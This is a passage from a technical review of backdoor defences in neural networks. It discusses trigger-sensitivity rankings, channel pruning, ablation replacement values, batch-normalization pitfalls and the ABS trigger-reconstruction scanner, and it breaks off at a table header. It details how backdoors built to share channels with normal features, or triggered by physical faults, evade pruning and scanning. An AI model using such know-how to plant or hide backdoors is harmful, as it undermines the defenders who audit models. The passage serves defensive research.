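$$\mathrm{TAC}_k^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\left\lVert F_k^{(l)}(x)-F_k^{(l)}(\delta(x))\right\rVert_2 ,$$

where $D$ is a set of clean pictures, $\delta(x)$ is picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $F_k^{(l)}(x)$ is the channel's feature map on $x$. The double bars mean that the researcher squares the change at each position, adds up the squares and takes the square root.

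TAC measures how much a channel responds to the trigger, not how much it contributes to the attack. In a 4 by 4 feature map, TAC is 3 if the trigger raises one position by 3, and $\sqrt{16\times 9}=12$, or four times as large, if it raises all 16 positions by 3. But a ResNet computes its class scores from each channel's average over positions in the last convolutional layer, and that average rises 16 times as much in the second case. TAC also leaves out the weights from the channel to the classes, and it has no sign, so a channel that the trigger suppresses can score as high as one that it activates.

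Even so, TAC often picks out channels that the attack depends on. Xu, Koffas and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, zeroed the weights of every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold, and repeated this with many thresholds. For each of ten common attacks, at least one threshold gave a low ASR and a high clean accuracy. This is good evidence for the removal claim, because it shows that each attack has a blocking set that can be removed with little harm to the classifier.

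Xu, Koffas and colleagues provide weaker evidence about how many channels a backdoor needs. They plot their results against the threshold rather than the number of channels, and a low threshold may delete many channels that the attack doesn't need. They could also use each attack's success rate (ASR) to find its best threshold, but a defender without the trigger cannot measure that rate.

#### Estimating the response without the trigger

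Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate TAC from clean pictures alone. They use a signed version, the average of the triggered activation minus the clean one, in the layer just before the class scores. Their idea is that the trigger moves a picture's activations by a small amount that is nevertheless enough to change the label. So for each class $k$ they look for the smallest single shift $s$ that would give every clean picture that label:

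$$\min_s \tfrac12\lVert s\rVert_2^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (w_k-w_j)^\top(\bar a_i+s)\ge 0 \ \text{ for every picture } i \text{ and class } j\neq k .$$

Here $\bar a_i$ is the list of channel activations on picture $i$, and $w_k$ is the list of weights from the channels to class $k$. In a backdoored network, the target class needs an unusually small shift. In six backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, the size of the target class's shift was 2.35 to 2.92 standard deviations below the average over classes, and no other class was more than 0.55 below. The entries of the shift also correlated strongly with the channels' true TAC values and identified the high-TAC channels more accurately than earlier methods.

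Deleting channels according to this estimate worked much less well. Pruning 20% of the channels reduced the average ASR over the six attacks from 99.71% to 46.02%, and clean accuracy from 93.73% to 90.69%. After pruning, 0.32% of triggered pictures were still classified as the target for one attack and 87.60% for another.

Pruning reduced the patch attack's ASR to 37.74%, but it returned to 100% when Iwahana and colleagues retrained the pruned network on clean pictures. Clean pictures cannot teach a network to respond to a patch, so presumably enough of the original backdoor had survived the pruning. An ASR measured immediately after pruning can therefore understate what the remaining channels can do.

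These results suggest that identifying the channels most sensitive to the trigger is only part of the problem. They are consistent with the results of Xu, Koffas and colleagues, who knew the trigger and varied the threshold. Some rankings are designed to measure contribution more directly. Shapley pruning, for example, averages a channel's effect over many combinations of other channels.

### Ranking channels by their weights

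Zheng and colleagues used TAC only for analysis, since a defender doesn't have the trigger. Their pruning rule uses the network's weights and no pictures. It relies on the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input. A small patch that causes a large change in a channel suggests that the channel's Lipschitz constant is high.

Computing the exact constant is difficult, but multiplying the sensitivity of the channel's own filter by the sensitivities of all the earlier layers gives an upper bound. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so only the channel's own filter matters for the comparison. Zheng and colleagues arrange the filter's weights as a matrix and compute $\sigma(W_k)$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. They include the rescaling from batch normalization in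 these weights. The rule deletes channel $k$ if

$$\sigma(W_k) > \mu + u\,s ,$$

where $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of these values within the layer. The user chooses $u$, and Zheng and colleagues set it to 3 on CIFAR-10.

This rule fixes a threshold, so the number of deleted channels varies with the network, up to a limit. In any list of numbers, at most one in ten can be more than three standard deviations above the mean. (In general, at most a fraction $1/(1+u^2)$ can be more than $u$ standard deviations above it.) The rule can therefore delete at most 51 channels from a layer of 512, and at most six from a layer of 64.

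On an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the rule reduced the average ASR over seven attacks from 98.72% to 2.81%, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.67 points. This compares with the 68% to 82% in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. The networks and attacks differ, but the ranking alone could account for most of the gap. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues pruned every layer, so their result does not show that any single layer contains a small blocking set.

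Later studies got worse results from the same rule. All three rows below are for a patch backdoor in an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10:

| Study | Clean accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | 93.86%, 93.46% | 100%, 1.38% |
| Iwahana and colleagues | 93.81%, 91.30% | 100%, 33.10% |
| Xu, Koffas and colleagues | 93.13%, 88.99% | 100%, 49.02% |

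The patches, training schedules and poisoning rates differed, and any of these differences could matter. The claim that pruning sensitive channels stops the patch attack is about particular trained networks, so a researcher who trains another network should test it again.

### Controls for a necessity claim

Clean accuracy is the usual check that pruning has not wrecked the network. Iwahana and colleagues report two examples of why this check matters, both from ten-class networks with a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image. One pruning method left a network with 12.36% clean accuracy and an ASR of 0%. Another method left a different network with 10.23% clean accuracy and an ASR of 100%.

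Guessing would give a clean accuracy of about 10%, so both networks were essentially broken. A broken network often gives nearly every picture the same label, so ASR is close to 100% if that label is the target and close to zero otherwise. Zheng and colleagues saw something similar when they lowered $u$ towards zero, which deleted far more channels. For some attacks, ASR dropped to almost zero and then jumped to 100%.

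Damage to a single class can be hard to see in overall clean accuracy. Suppose a backdoor's target class is "airplane", and pruning leaves a CIFAR-10 network unable to output that label but otherwise unharmed. ASR falls to zero, but clean accuracy falls by at most ten points because airplanes are only a tenth of the test pictures. The loss is harder to see with more classes. In the face network of Liu and colleagues, which had the same number of pictures of each person, losing the target person completely would lower clean accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

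The ranking by clean activity makes this more likely. A channel that responds to one person out of 1,283 is inactive on nearly all clean pictures, so its average activation is low and it is removed early. Nothing suggests that this happened in the face network, but overall accuracy cannot rule it out. Reporting clean accuracy separately for the target class would show whether it happened.

Another control is to delete random sets of the same size. Its value depends on that size. In the ten-channel example with a margin of 7, a random tenth of the layer contains one of the ten channels on average, and almost never the seven that must be deleted to stop the attack. If deleting a chosen tenth does stop it, the choice must have been informative. A random three quarters of the layer, however, contains at least seven of the ten about 78% of the time, so stopping the attack by deleting that much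 is unremarkable. The result that needs explaining is that clean accuracy remains high, so the researcher should compare both the attack success rate and clean accuracy with those for the random sets.

The random channels should also come from the same layer and have similar activity on clean pictures. Otherwise the comparison may only show that less active channels are safer to delete than more active ones. Yavuz used random neurons as a control in the activation experiments on language models, and removal experiments need the same kind of control.

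Once the attack fails, the researcher should check which labels the triggered pictures get. Robust accuracy counts the pictures that return to their original class, but a table of original against predicted labels also shows which wrong labels the others get. If only the patched cats become frogs, the patch still disrupts the network, and the deletion has only changed the wrong label. If pictures of every class become frogs, the network has probably acquired a new default label.

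This also affects how to read the results of Liu and colleagues. In the face network, a triggered picture that the network assigns to a third person counts as a failed attack. The traffic-sign attack had no fixed target, so they defined its ASR as one minus the ratio of accuracy on triggered signs to accuracy on clean ones, which means that every additional wrong label on a triggered sign raises the ASR. The remaining 35% means that accuracy on signs with the sticker was 65% of accuracy on signs without it, and it is not directly comparable with the 0% for faces.

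When a classifier has only two classes, a failed attack always means a correct label. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, where a small, fully connected network classifies computer-network traffic as benign or malicious. The trigger was an unusual value in one of 121 input features. An active path is a chain of weights from an input to the output that passes only through units with nonzero activations. Høyheim and colleagues found the paths that were often active for records containing the trigger, and deleted the first weights in those paths, between the trigger feature and the first hidden layer.

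Before the deletion, the network recognised 5.19% of malicious records that carried the trigger. Afterwards it recognised 90.91%, the same as for malicious records without the trigger, and overall accuracy on clean data was unchanged. The deletion is a very good repair but limited evidence about where the backdoor is inside the network, because any backdoor stops working if the network can no longer detect its trigger. Covering the corner of a picture where the trigger patch goes would have much the same effect on an image backdoor.

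### Backdoors that share channels with normal classification

All these experiments work best when the network can classify clean pictures without the channels that the attack needs, but a backdoor can also use channels that clean inputs need. Liu and colleagues built face, speech and traffic-sign networks so that clean and triggered inputs share channels. In the face network, about 84% of the last convolutional layer was inactive on both.

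Pruning the least active channels first then failed as a defence. In the face network, clean accuracy was already below 23% by the time ASR dropped. In the speech network, reducing ASR to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, ASR stayed high even as clean accuracy fell.

Pruning by clean activity is bound to work poorly here, because it removes the shared channels last. Ranking by TAC should be a harder test for the backdoor, because it uses the trigger itself. Xu, Koffas and colleagues applied it to a backdoor designed to spread over many channels, and found that deleting the channels most sensitive to the trigger also lowered clean accuracy. No threshold separated the backdoor from clean performance as well as for the ten common attacks. Four existing pruning defences lowered the average ASR only from 98.04% to 91.71%,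 whereas the same defences left an ordinary patch backdoor with an average ASR of 33.90%.

The removal claim can still be true of such a network, since deleting all the shared channels stops the attack. But the claim is then nearly uninformative, because the same deletion stops the network from recognising cats. Deleting whole channels is too coarse to separate the two functions. Liu and colleagues point out that a backdoor can depend on how strongly a channel is active rather than on whether it is active at all, and deletion removes every level of activity.

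Retraining can work where deletion does not, because it adjusts a channel's weights without removing the channel. In the ordinary traffic-sign network, retraining alone left the attack success rate at 92%. Liu and colleagues attribute this to clean pictures not activating the backdoor channels, so that retraining does not change those channels' weights. In the network with shared channels, clean pictures do activate the backdoor channels, and the same retraining reduced the attack success rate from 90% to 42%.

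## Zero, mean and other replacement values in ablation

Removing a channel means replacing its activation with some number, and zero is only one option. Later layers process a zero like any other input. If a channel is normally at 5, setting it to zero is a large change that can alter the predicted label for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. A channel can therefore look necessary with one replacement value and unnecessary with another.

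### What each replacement value removes

Five kinds of replacement are common:

- Zero ablation sets the channel to zero at every position.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen set of pictures, called the reference set.
- Resample ablation copies the channel's activation from another picture, drawn at random from a reference set.
- Counterfactual ablation copies the activation from a matched picture that differs only in the feature under study. For a backdoor, this is the clean copy of the same picture.
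- Optimal ablation uses the constant that changes the network's predictions least, which the researcher finds by gradient descent.

Zero, mean and optimal ablation all give the channel a constant value, so it no longer carries information about the picture. In a picture of a cat with the patch, this removes the channel's response to both the patch and the cat. Resample ablation also removes both, but adds information about another picture. Counterfactual ablation removes only the response to the patch, which is why the exact relation $R(S) = A(N \setminus S)$ holds for it and not for the others.

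A constant can still carry information about the reference set as a whole. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that mean and resample ablation delete what varies across the reference set and keep what stays the same. Their example is a tiny network compiled from a short program, so its correct wiring is known. The network computes the proportion of characters so far that are x's, and it uses one of its connections only for the position of each character. Every input has the same positions, so resampling that connection changes nothing, while zeroing it erases the positions. The connection is therefore necessary under zero ablation but not under resample ablation, and both results are correct.

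If every picture in the reference set has the trigger, mean ablation holds the channel at its triggered level, because the average includes the trigger's effect. A researcher who averaged over the triggered test pictures could therefore ablate the channels that drive the attack and see no drop in ASR.

Optimal ablation has the same weakness. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) introduced the method, which uses the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to those of the full model. The full model predicts "airplane" on triggered pictures, so the best constant for those pictures keeps the attack working. To test the removal claim, a researcher would have to choose the constant using clean pictures.

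Li and Janson also distinguish two ways ablation can do damage. Deletion is the loss of information that the network was using. Spoofing is the insertion of misleading information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put its later layers into states that never occurred in training. All methods whose replacement value doesn't depend on the input delete the same information, so any damage such a method does beyond that of optimal ablation comes entirely from spoofing.

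They measured this excess in the language model GPT-2 Small, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right next word is "John". For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Most of the loss from zeroing a typical component therefore came from the zero value itself, not from the missing information. Optimal ablation also gave the ranking of components closest to that of counterfactual ablation, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.825 for mean and 0.590 for zero ablation.

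Setting a neuron to zero can itself trigger a backdoor. In *Don't Trigger Me!*, Salem, Backes and Zhang (2020) trained image classifiers to give the target label whenever a chosen neuron was set to zero.

### A dose scale for replacement values

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place all these replacement values on one scale. They worked with language models that judged statements true or false, and paired each statement with a partner that had the opposite answer. Suppose a unit has one activation on the present input and another on its partner. Let $m$ be the midpoint of the two and $\Delta$ the partner's value minus the present one. Replacing the activation with $v$ then gives a dose of

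$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}.$$

The same arithmetic applies to a triggered picture and its clean copy. A dose of $\lambda = +1$ sets the channel to its triggered value, $-1$ sets it to its clean value, and 0 sets it halfway between them. The share of the trigger's effect on the channel that survives the ablation is $(1+\lambda)/2$, so a dose of $-1$ removes all of the effect and a dose of 0 removes half.

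In a simplified example with two channels, each channel's activation is constant across clean pictures. The dormant channel rises from 0.2 to 7 when the trigger appears, so $m = 3.6$ and $\Delta = 0.2 - 7 = -6.8$. The suppressed channel falls from 5 to 0.5, so $m = 2.75$ and $\Delta = 4.5$.

| Replacement | Dormant channel: value | Dose | Suppressed channel: value | Dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (triggered value) | 7 | +1 | 0.5 | +1 |
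| Zero | 0 | −1.06 | 0 | +1.22 |
| Mean of clean pictures | 0.2 | −1 | 5 | −1 |
| Mean, 10% of pictures triggered | 0.88 | −0.8 | 4.55 | −0.8 |
| Mean, half of pictures triggered | 3.6 | 0 | 2.75 | 0 |

For the dormant channel, zero and the clean mean are almost the same. For the suppressed channel, the clean mean restores normal activity, whereas zero pushes the channel further in the direction the trigger had already pushed it, leaving 111% of the trigger's effect.

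This can reverse the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose both channels are in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where contributions to the score add up. Each increase of 1 in the dormant channel, or decrease of 1 in the suppressed channel, raises the "airplane" score by 1 relative to the correct class, and the margin is 7.5. The trigger adds 6.8 through the dormant channel and 4.5 through the suppressed one. The total of 11.3 exceeds the margin, so the attack works.

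Setting the suppressed channel to its clean mean lowers the total to 6.8, and the attack fails. Setting it to zero instead raises the total to 11.8, so the attack succeeds by a wider margin than before. A researcher who used zero would conclude that the attack does not need this channel, even though restoring its normal activity is enough to stop the attack. Liu and colleagues had suggested that a backdoor might work by suppressing channels, and zero ablation is poorly suited to finding such a backdoor.

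Zeroing the suppressed channel also adds 5 to the "airplane" score, relative to the correct class, on clean pictures, which have no trigger. The model then classifies any clean picture with a margin below 5 as "airplane", so the ablation by itself produces some of the backdoor's behaviour.

The choice of replacement value matters less for the dormant channel, but it can still change the result. Replacing the channel's value with zero leaves a total of 4.3, and replacing it with the clean mean leaves 4.5. Either replacement stops the attack. Using the mean of a half-triggered set leaves 7.9, which is above the margin, so the attack still works.

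#### Doses on individual pictures

Real channels vary from picture to picture, so a single replacement value gives a different dose each time. The differences are greatest where the trigger barely changes the channel, because $\Delta$ is then small. Suppose a channel that responds to fur is at 4 on a clean cat and 4.5 on the patched one, and its mean over clean pictures of all classes is 1. Mean ablation on the patched cat gives

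$$\lambda = \frac{2(4.25 - 1)}{-0.5} = -13 .$$

The ablation moves the channel by 3.5, but only 0.5 of that undoes the trigger's effect. The remaining 3 removes evidence for "cat", which may make the picture easier to push towards "airplane". Ahmad and colleagues similarly found that, in the language models, mean ablation gave some pairs doses as large as 5.1 in absolute value, although the average dose was close to zero.

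With resample ablation, the dose depends on which reference picture is randomly drawn. If half the pictures in the reference set are triggered, the dose is near $+1$ about half the time, which removes nothing, and near $-1$ the rest of the time. The doses average 0, although almost no individual picture gets a dose of 0.

#### How far the scale applies

The formula is only a change of units, so it is valid for any channel with two different values. Ahmad and colleagues also claim that the effect on later parts of the network changes in proportion to the dose. They tested this by setting one or two important neurons to several doses and measuring how much each of 81 later units contributed to the answer. For 68 of these units, the contribution clearly rose or fell with the dose. Straight lines fitted at doses of $+1$, 0 and $-1$ predicted the results at $\pm\tfrac12$ fairly well, explaining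 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model. The response levelled off beyond $-1$.

This evidence comes from four language models on one true-or-false task and a check on GPT-2 Small, and it covers only doses between $-1$ and $+1$. In a ResNet's last convolutional layer, contributions add up, so no experiment is needed to establish proportionality. In earlier layers, the effects pass through more ReLUs, so a dose of $+1.22$ might do much more than we would expect from the extra 11%, or nothing at all.

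Ahmad and colleagues use the scale mainly to explain compensation. They argue that the units that seem to compensate for an ablated unit were already opposing it before the ablation.

### Why zero can do less damage than the mean

Mean ablation can damage an image classifier more than zero ablation does. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) ablated increasing numbers of channels in 11-layer convolutional networks without backdoors, trained on CIFAR-10. They set the channels either to zero or to their mean over the training set, computed separately for each position in the feature map. Zeroing did significantly less damage to the networks' performance, so they used zero in all their other experiments.

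Studies of language models usually find that replacing removed parts with their average output (mean ablation) preserves accuracy better than replacing them with zero (zero ablation). García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, 2024) removed parts of GPT-2 Small that had little effect on a task, such as predicting the last letter of a three-letter acronym. These parts were attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which are larger blocks of neurons. With zero ablation, they could shrink the model by only about 20% before its accuracy fell sharply. With mean ablation, a version 33% smaller than the original, with only two attention heads left, still got every acronym in the validation set right.

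The contrast is not always this strong. Li and Subramani repeated their circuit experiments with mean ablation on six tasks and five language models. For circuits made of attention heads and MLPs, the drops in accuracy from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. Their necessity score, which compares the damage from ablating a circuit with the damage from ablating random components, was slightly higher with the mean than with zero (0.59 against 0.56 for one of their two methods of finding circuits). They call zero an arbitrary value, but using it instead of the mean made little difference to their conclusions about these circuits.

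The difference between image and language models most likely depends on how normal a value zero is for each kind of unit. After a ReLU, a channel is often at zero. If a channel is at 0 on nine pictures out of ten and at 8 on the tenth, its mean is 0.8, a value it never takes. Zeroing the channel leaves the nine pictures unchanged, while mean ablation adds a faint false signal to each of them. When a researcher replaces hundreds of channels with their means at once, later layers receive faint evidence of hundreds of features that are not in the picture.

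An attention head or MLP has no ReLU on its output. It adds a list of positive and negative numbers to a running total that every later component receives, and the average of these lists across inputs is generally not zero. García-Carrasco and colleagues point out that mean ablation replaces the component with a constant, so later components still get roughly the total they normally receive. Zero ablation also removes this constant.

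This explanation is plausible but incomplete. In the example of the silent channel, the mean has a lower average squared error than zero (5.76 compared with 6.4), so it would be the safer replacement if the rest of the network were linear. For zero to do less damage, small errors on many pictures must matter more than a slightly larger error on a few, presumably because of the ReLUs in later layers. Morcos and colleagues did not test this.

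Their result also concerns accuracy on clean images. A replacement value that lowers this accuracy only slightly can still be a poor choice for testing a backdoor, as the suppressed channel shows.

### Choosing a value and a reference set

The choice of replacement value hardly matters for channels that are close to zero on clean pictures, because zero, the clean mean and the clean copy's value are then nearly the same. These channels include the dormant ones that Gu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues described. The choice does matter for channels that the trigger suppresses and for channels that are also active on clean pictures. Ablating with zero alone therefore gives the least evidence about necessity when a backdoor is designed to share channels with normal classification.

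The right value also depends on the question. A defender who plans to delete channels needs to use the value that deletion leaves behind, because only that value shows how the network will behave without them. A researcher who wants to know whether the attack depends on the trigger's effect on a channel should undo only that effect. The best replacement is then the channel's activation on the clean copy of the same picture, which always gives a dose of exactly $-1$. This requires knowing the trigger, which is also necessary for measuring ASR.

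If the researcher needs a constant, the mean should come from pictures without the trigger. If a share $q$ of the reference set is triggered, the average dose is $2q-1$. The mean of a training set with 10% poisoning therefore gives a dose of about $-0.8$ and leaves a tenth of the trigger's effect in place. A test set that combines each clean picture with its triggered copy leaves half the effect.

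The reference set should probably leave out the target class too. Suppose the target is "airplane" and a channel has an activation of 6 on clean airplanes and 0 on the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. Its mean over the ten classes is 0.6, so mean ablation would add a little evidence for "airplane" to every patched cat image. Averaging over the clean versions of the images used to measure ASR avoids this, because ASR already excludes the target class.

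A researcher can replace a channel's activations with a separate mean for each position, as Morcos and colleagues did, or with one mean for the whole map. This choice also matters in every convolutional layer of a ResNet except the last, where both methods give the same scores because the network then averages over positions. In earlier layers, a channel that responds to the corner of the picture has a high mean there and a low one elsewhere. Using a single mean would spread that response over the whole picture, giving the next layer a pattern it may never have received.

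### Different operations called pruning

Pruning sounds like zero ablation, but it doesn't always set a channel to zero. In many image classifiers, a channel's filter output $u$ passes through batch normalization and then a ReLU:

$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\gamma\,\frac{u-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta\right),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation stored during training (the running mean and deviation), and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. A researcher can "prune" the channel by zeroing its filter, by zeroing the scale and shift, or by zeroing the finished map after the ReLU.

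Suppose the running mean is $-2$, the standard deviation 1, the scale 1 and the shift 0. If the researcher zeroes only the filter, $u$ is 0 at every position, and batch normalization turns it into $(0-(-2))/1 = 2$. The ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the supposedly deleted channel outputs 2 at every position in every picture, which is two standard deviations above its usual level before the ReLU.

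The table shows what remains after each operation in this case and when the shift is 1 instead. It includes a fourth operation, in which the researcher zeroes the scale but keeps the shift.

| Operation | Constant left with shift 0 | Constant left with shift 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the filter only | 2 | 3 |
| Zero the scale, keep the shift | 0 | 1 |
| Zero the scale and the shift | 0 | 0 |
| Zero the map after the ReLU | 0 | 0 |

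Zeroing the filter leaves a positive constant whenever $\beta - \gamma\mu/\sigma$ is above zero. A running mean of $+2$ and a shift of 0, with $\gamma/\sigma = 1$, would instead give $-2$, which the ReLU turns into zero.

If zeroing the filter leaves a constant in the channel, the channel is still ablated, but to a value the researcher did not intend. If the dormant channel were left at 2, the dose would be about $-0.47$ instead of $-1.06$. About 26% of the trigger's effect on that channel would remain, and it would now appear on clean pictures too.

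The main pruning defences do not all use the same operation. Liu and colleagues remove the pruned channels from the layer, so the next layer receives nothing from them. This has the same effect as zeroing their maps after the ReLU.

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* describes zeroing a neuron's weights but always keeping its bias, the constant added before the ReLU, to avoid extra harm to clean accuracy. In networks with batch normalization, the method applies pruning to the scale and shift parameters instead. Keeping the bias then seems to correspond to zeroing the scale and keeping the shift, so a pruned channel with a positive shift would still output a constant positive value.

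Zheng and colleagues define pruning as multiplying the channel's convolution weights by zero. Read literally, this leaves a constant of 2 in the example. But their ranking treats the convolution and batch normalization as a single layer, and zeroing that whole layer would remove the constant too. This ambiguity is another possible reason why later studies got worse results from the same rule, since two researchers could follow the definition and get different networks.

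In a ResNet, the effect of zeroing a channel also depends on where it is zeroed. The network adds the normalized output of each block's last convolution to the block's input, which carries the results of earlier blocks, and then applies a ReLU. Zeroing the normalization's scale and shift for a channel removes only what the last convolution contributed to it. Zeroing the channel's map after the ReLU also removes what earlier blocks contributed, so it may stop an attack that would still work after the first operation.

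Retraining can also change the leftover constant. During training, batch normalization recalculates the mean and standard deviation from the current images. For a channel whose filter is zero, the new mean is zero, and the constant moves towards the shift. In the example, it would fall from 2 to 0 even if retraining left every weight unchanged. Some of the improvement after pruning and retraining could therefore come from removing the constant that pruning left behind.

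## Stimulation experiments on single neurons

The most detailed stimulation experiment on backdoored networks is Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), the scanner that varies one neuron at a time while the network processes a clean picture. The name comes from electrical brain stimulation, a nineteenth-century technique in which an experimenter applies a current to selected brain cells and observes the response. (The Liu and colleagues who built ABS are a different group from the one behind *Fine-Pruning*.)

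### The neuron stimulation function

For each neuron, ABS measures how the class scores change as that neuron's activation varies. It runs a clean image through the network and records the activations in the neuron's layer. It then holds every other neuron in the layer at its recorded value and varies the neuron's own activation, $x$. The neuron stimulation function $Z_i(x)$ gives the score of class $i$ at activation $x$.

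This is close to measuring $A(S)$ for a set with one member. But $A(S)$ uses the activation that the trigger produces, and a scanner does not have the trigger. ABS therefore has to try many activation levels, which makes the test easier to pass. A flat curve is good evidence that the neuron is not sufficient on that picture, because a neuron that forces the target label at its triggered activation must force it at some level. A high point shows only that some activation would be enough, and the trigger may not produce that activation.

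Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a small network that has two labels, "airplane" and "car". One neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean picture and 70 on a triggered one. As the neuron's activation varies on the clean picture, the "car" score peaks sharply near 70, rising from 0.1 to 1.2 and changing the label. Another neuron in the same layer produces no such peak.

The score can peak, rather than simply rise, because of the ReLUs in later layers. Suppose two units in the next layer switch on at different levels, and the "car" score is

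$$Z(x) = 0.1 + 0.11\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-60) - 0.22\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-70).$$

The score stays at 0.1 until $x$ reaches 60, climbs to 1.2 at 70, drops back to 0.1 at 80 and keeps falling. (These weights are invented to match the numbers in the example.) Someone who stimulated this neuron at 100 would get a "car" score of −2.1 and might conclude that the neuron has nothing to do with the backdoor.

Every stimulation function in a ReLU network consists of straight segments that meet at bends, so finding all the bends gives the exact curve. But each layer can add bends to every segment from the layer before, so the number of segments can grow like $N^k$ with $N$ neurons per layer and $k$ layers to cross. The exact calculation took hours on a ResNet.

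### Sampling the curve and choosing candidates

ABS therefore samples the curve, starting from the neuron's activation on the clean picture and trying higher and lower values. It runs only the later layers each time. If three neighbouring points do not lie on a line, it adds more points between them. At high activation values, it takes larger and larger steps once the slopes stop changing, and ends the search if the slopes stay constant.

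Sampling can miss a narrow peak. In the invented example, the score is 0.1 at 20, 50 and 80, so sampling only these points would make the curve look flat and miss the peak at 70. To reduce this risk, ABS samples the curves of different labels at different points. If one label's curve bends, ABS takes extra samples, which may reveal a peak in another label's curve.

ABS then ranks the neurons. For each neuron and label, it finds how far the neuron can raise the label's score above its clean value on each picture, leaving out pictures that already belong to that class. It keeps the smallest rise, because a trigger should work on any picture. For example, a neuron that raises the "airplane" score by 9 on a picture of a cat but by only 1 on a picture of a truck gets a 1.

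ABS then subtracts the rise for the neuron's second-best label from the rise for its best, and ranks neurons by this difference. Liu and colleagues show that a large rise alone does not identify a backdoor neuron. In one CIFAR-10 network, an ordinary neuron raised two labels by similar amounts, presumably because it responds to a feature that the two classes share. A neuron belonging to the backdoor should raise mainly the target label.

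### Activations that no picture produces

A neuron may reach its peak only at a level that no picture would cause. Driving the ten example channels at twice their triggered activations has the same problem, but the stimulation in these single-neuron experiments has no fixed upper limit.

The problem is easiest to see in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet, where almost any channel could force some label if turned up far enough. This is because almost every channel has a larger weight for one class than for any other. Suppose a channel's weight for "airplane" exceeds its weight for every other class by at least 0.1. If the "airplane" logit on a picture is 7 below the highest logit, raising the channel's average activation by a little over 70 will produce the label "airplane". But if the channel's average activation never exceeds 5 on real pictures, and its "airplane" weight is 0.1 above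 its weight for the correct class, the channel can raise the "airplane" logit by at most 0.5 relative to the correct class.

The scores in this layer also have no peak, because each is a straight line in $x$. The highest sampled value of each score depends on where the sampling ends.

In a backdoored digit classifier, Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary neuron and a backdoor neuron had similar stimulation functions, so both became candidates. They then ran all their pictures through the network, including triggered ones. The ordinary neuron's activation never exceeded 1.8, and at that level it did not raise the label's score. A triggered picture drove the backdoor neuron's activation to 10.4.

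Capping the stimulation at the highest activation that occurs on clean pictures would exclude the ordinary neuron's peak, but it would also miss any neuron that is dormant on clean pictures, as the best-known backdoor channels are. A researcher who has the trigger can use the triggered activations instead, most cleanly by transplanting them. A defender has to find out by other means whether a picture could drive the neuron to the stimulated level.

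### Searching for a trigger

ABS does this by trying to build a picture that produces the peak. For each candidate neuron, it searches for a patch that raises the neuron's activation while changing the rest of the layer as little as possible. The patch consists of a pattern and a mask, which determines the pixels that the pattern covers. For a patch, the main terms that the search minimises are

$$w_1 D - w_2\,a + w_3 M ,$$

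where $a$ is the candidate's activation, $D$ is the change in the other neurons, $M$ is the area of the mask and the $w$'s are weights. A large penalty applies if the mask exceeds a set size, usually 6% of the picture. Liu and colleagues also tested Instagram-style colour filters as triggers. For those, ABS searches for a simple transformation of the whole picture instead of a patch.

The search should fail for most ordinary neurons. Several of them usually respond to the same part of a picture, so a pattern that raises one neuron's activation also changes the others, which Liu and colleagues call confounding. They expect a backdoor neuron to be less entangled with its neighbours, because the trigger has to work whatever else the picture shows.

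ABS uses 30% of the available pictures to build the patch and the rest to test it. The reverse-engineered trigger's attack success rate (REASR) is the share of test pictures that the model assigns to the target label when the patch is applied.

A high REASR shows that a pattern in the picture is enough to produce the label, but not that the candidate neuron is enough. The penalty $D$ discourages changes to other neurons but does not prevent them, and the whole network processes the patched picture. A direct check would be to add the patch while holding the candidate at its clean value. If the label still changed, the patch would be acting through other neurons. Liu and colleagues do not report this check.

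In a later version of the program for TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition, Liu and colleagues added a term to the search that rewards a higher score for the target label. This makes the search more likely to find a working patch, but the patch can then succeed without relying on the neuron.

The search also assumes that the trigger is something in the picture. *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection in Embedded Neural Networks* (Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2026) connects backdoors with physical faults that disturb a network's calculations while it runs on a device, so the attacker in effect performs the stimulation. Such a backdoor could respond to stimulation inside the network even if no patch could trigger it, and ABS would then discard the neurons involved.

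### Results on 321 networks

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored networks and 144 clean ones, covering seven architectures and six datasets. They made 170 of the backdoored networks and downloaded the other seven. For most combinations of architecture and dataset, they used seven patches and filters at three poisoning rates (1%, 9% and 50%). They also used two faint patterns spread over the picture, at a poisoning rate of 50%. ABS received one clean picture per class and searched for a trigger from each of its ten best candidates.

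The table gives the highest REASR in any clean network, the lowest reported for any kind of trigger, and the average number of neurons counted as compromised.

| Dataset and network | Highest, clean | Lowest, backdoored | Compromised neurons |
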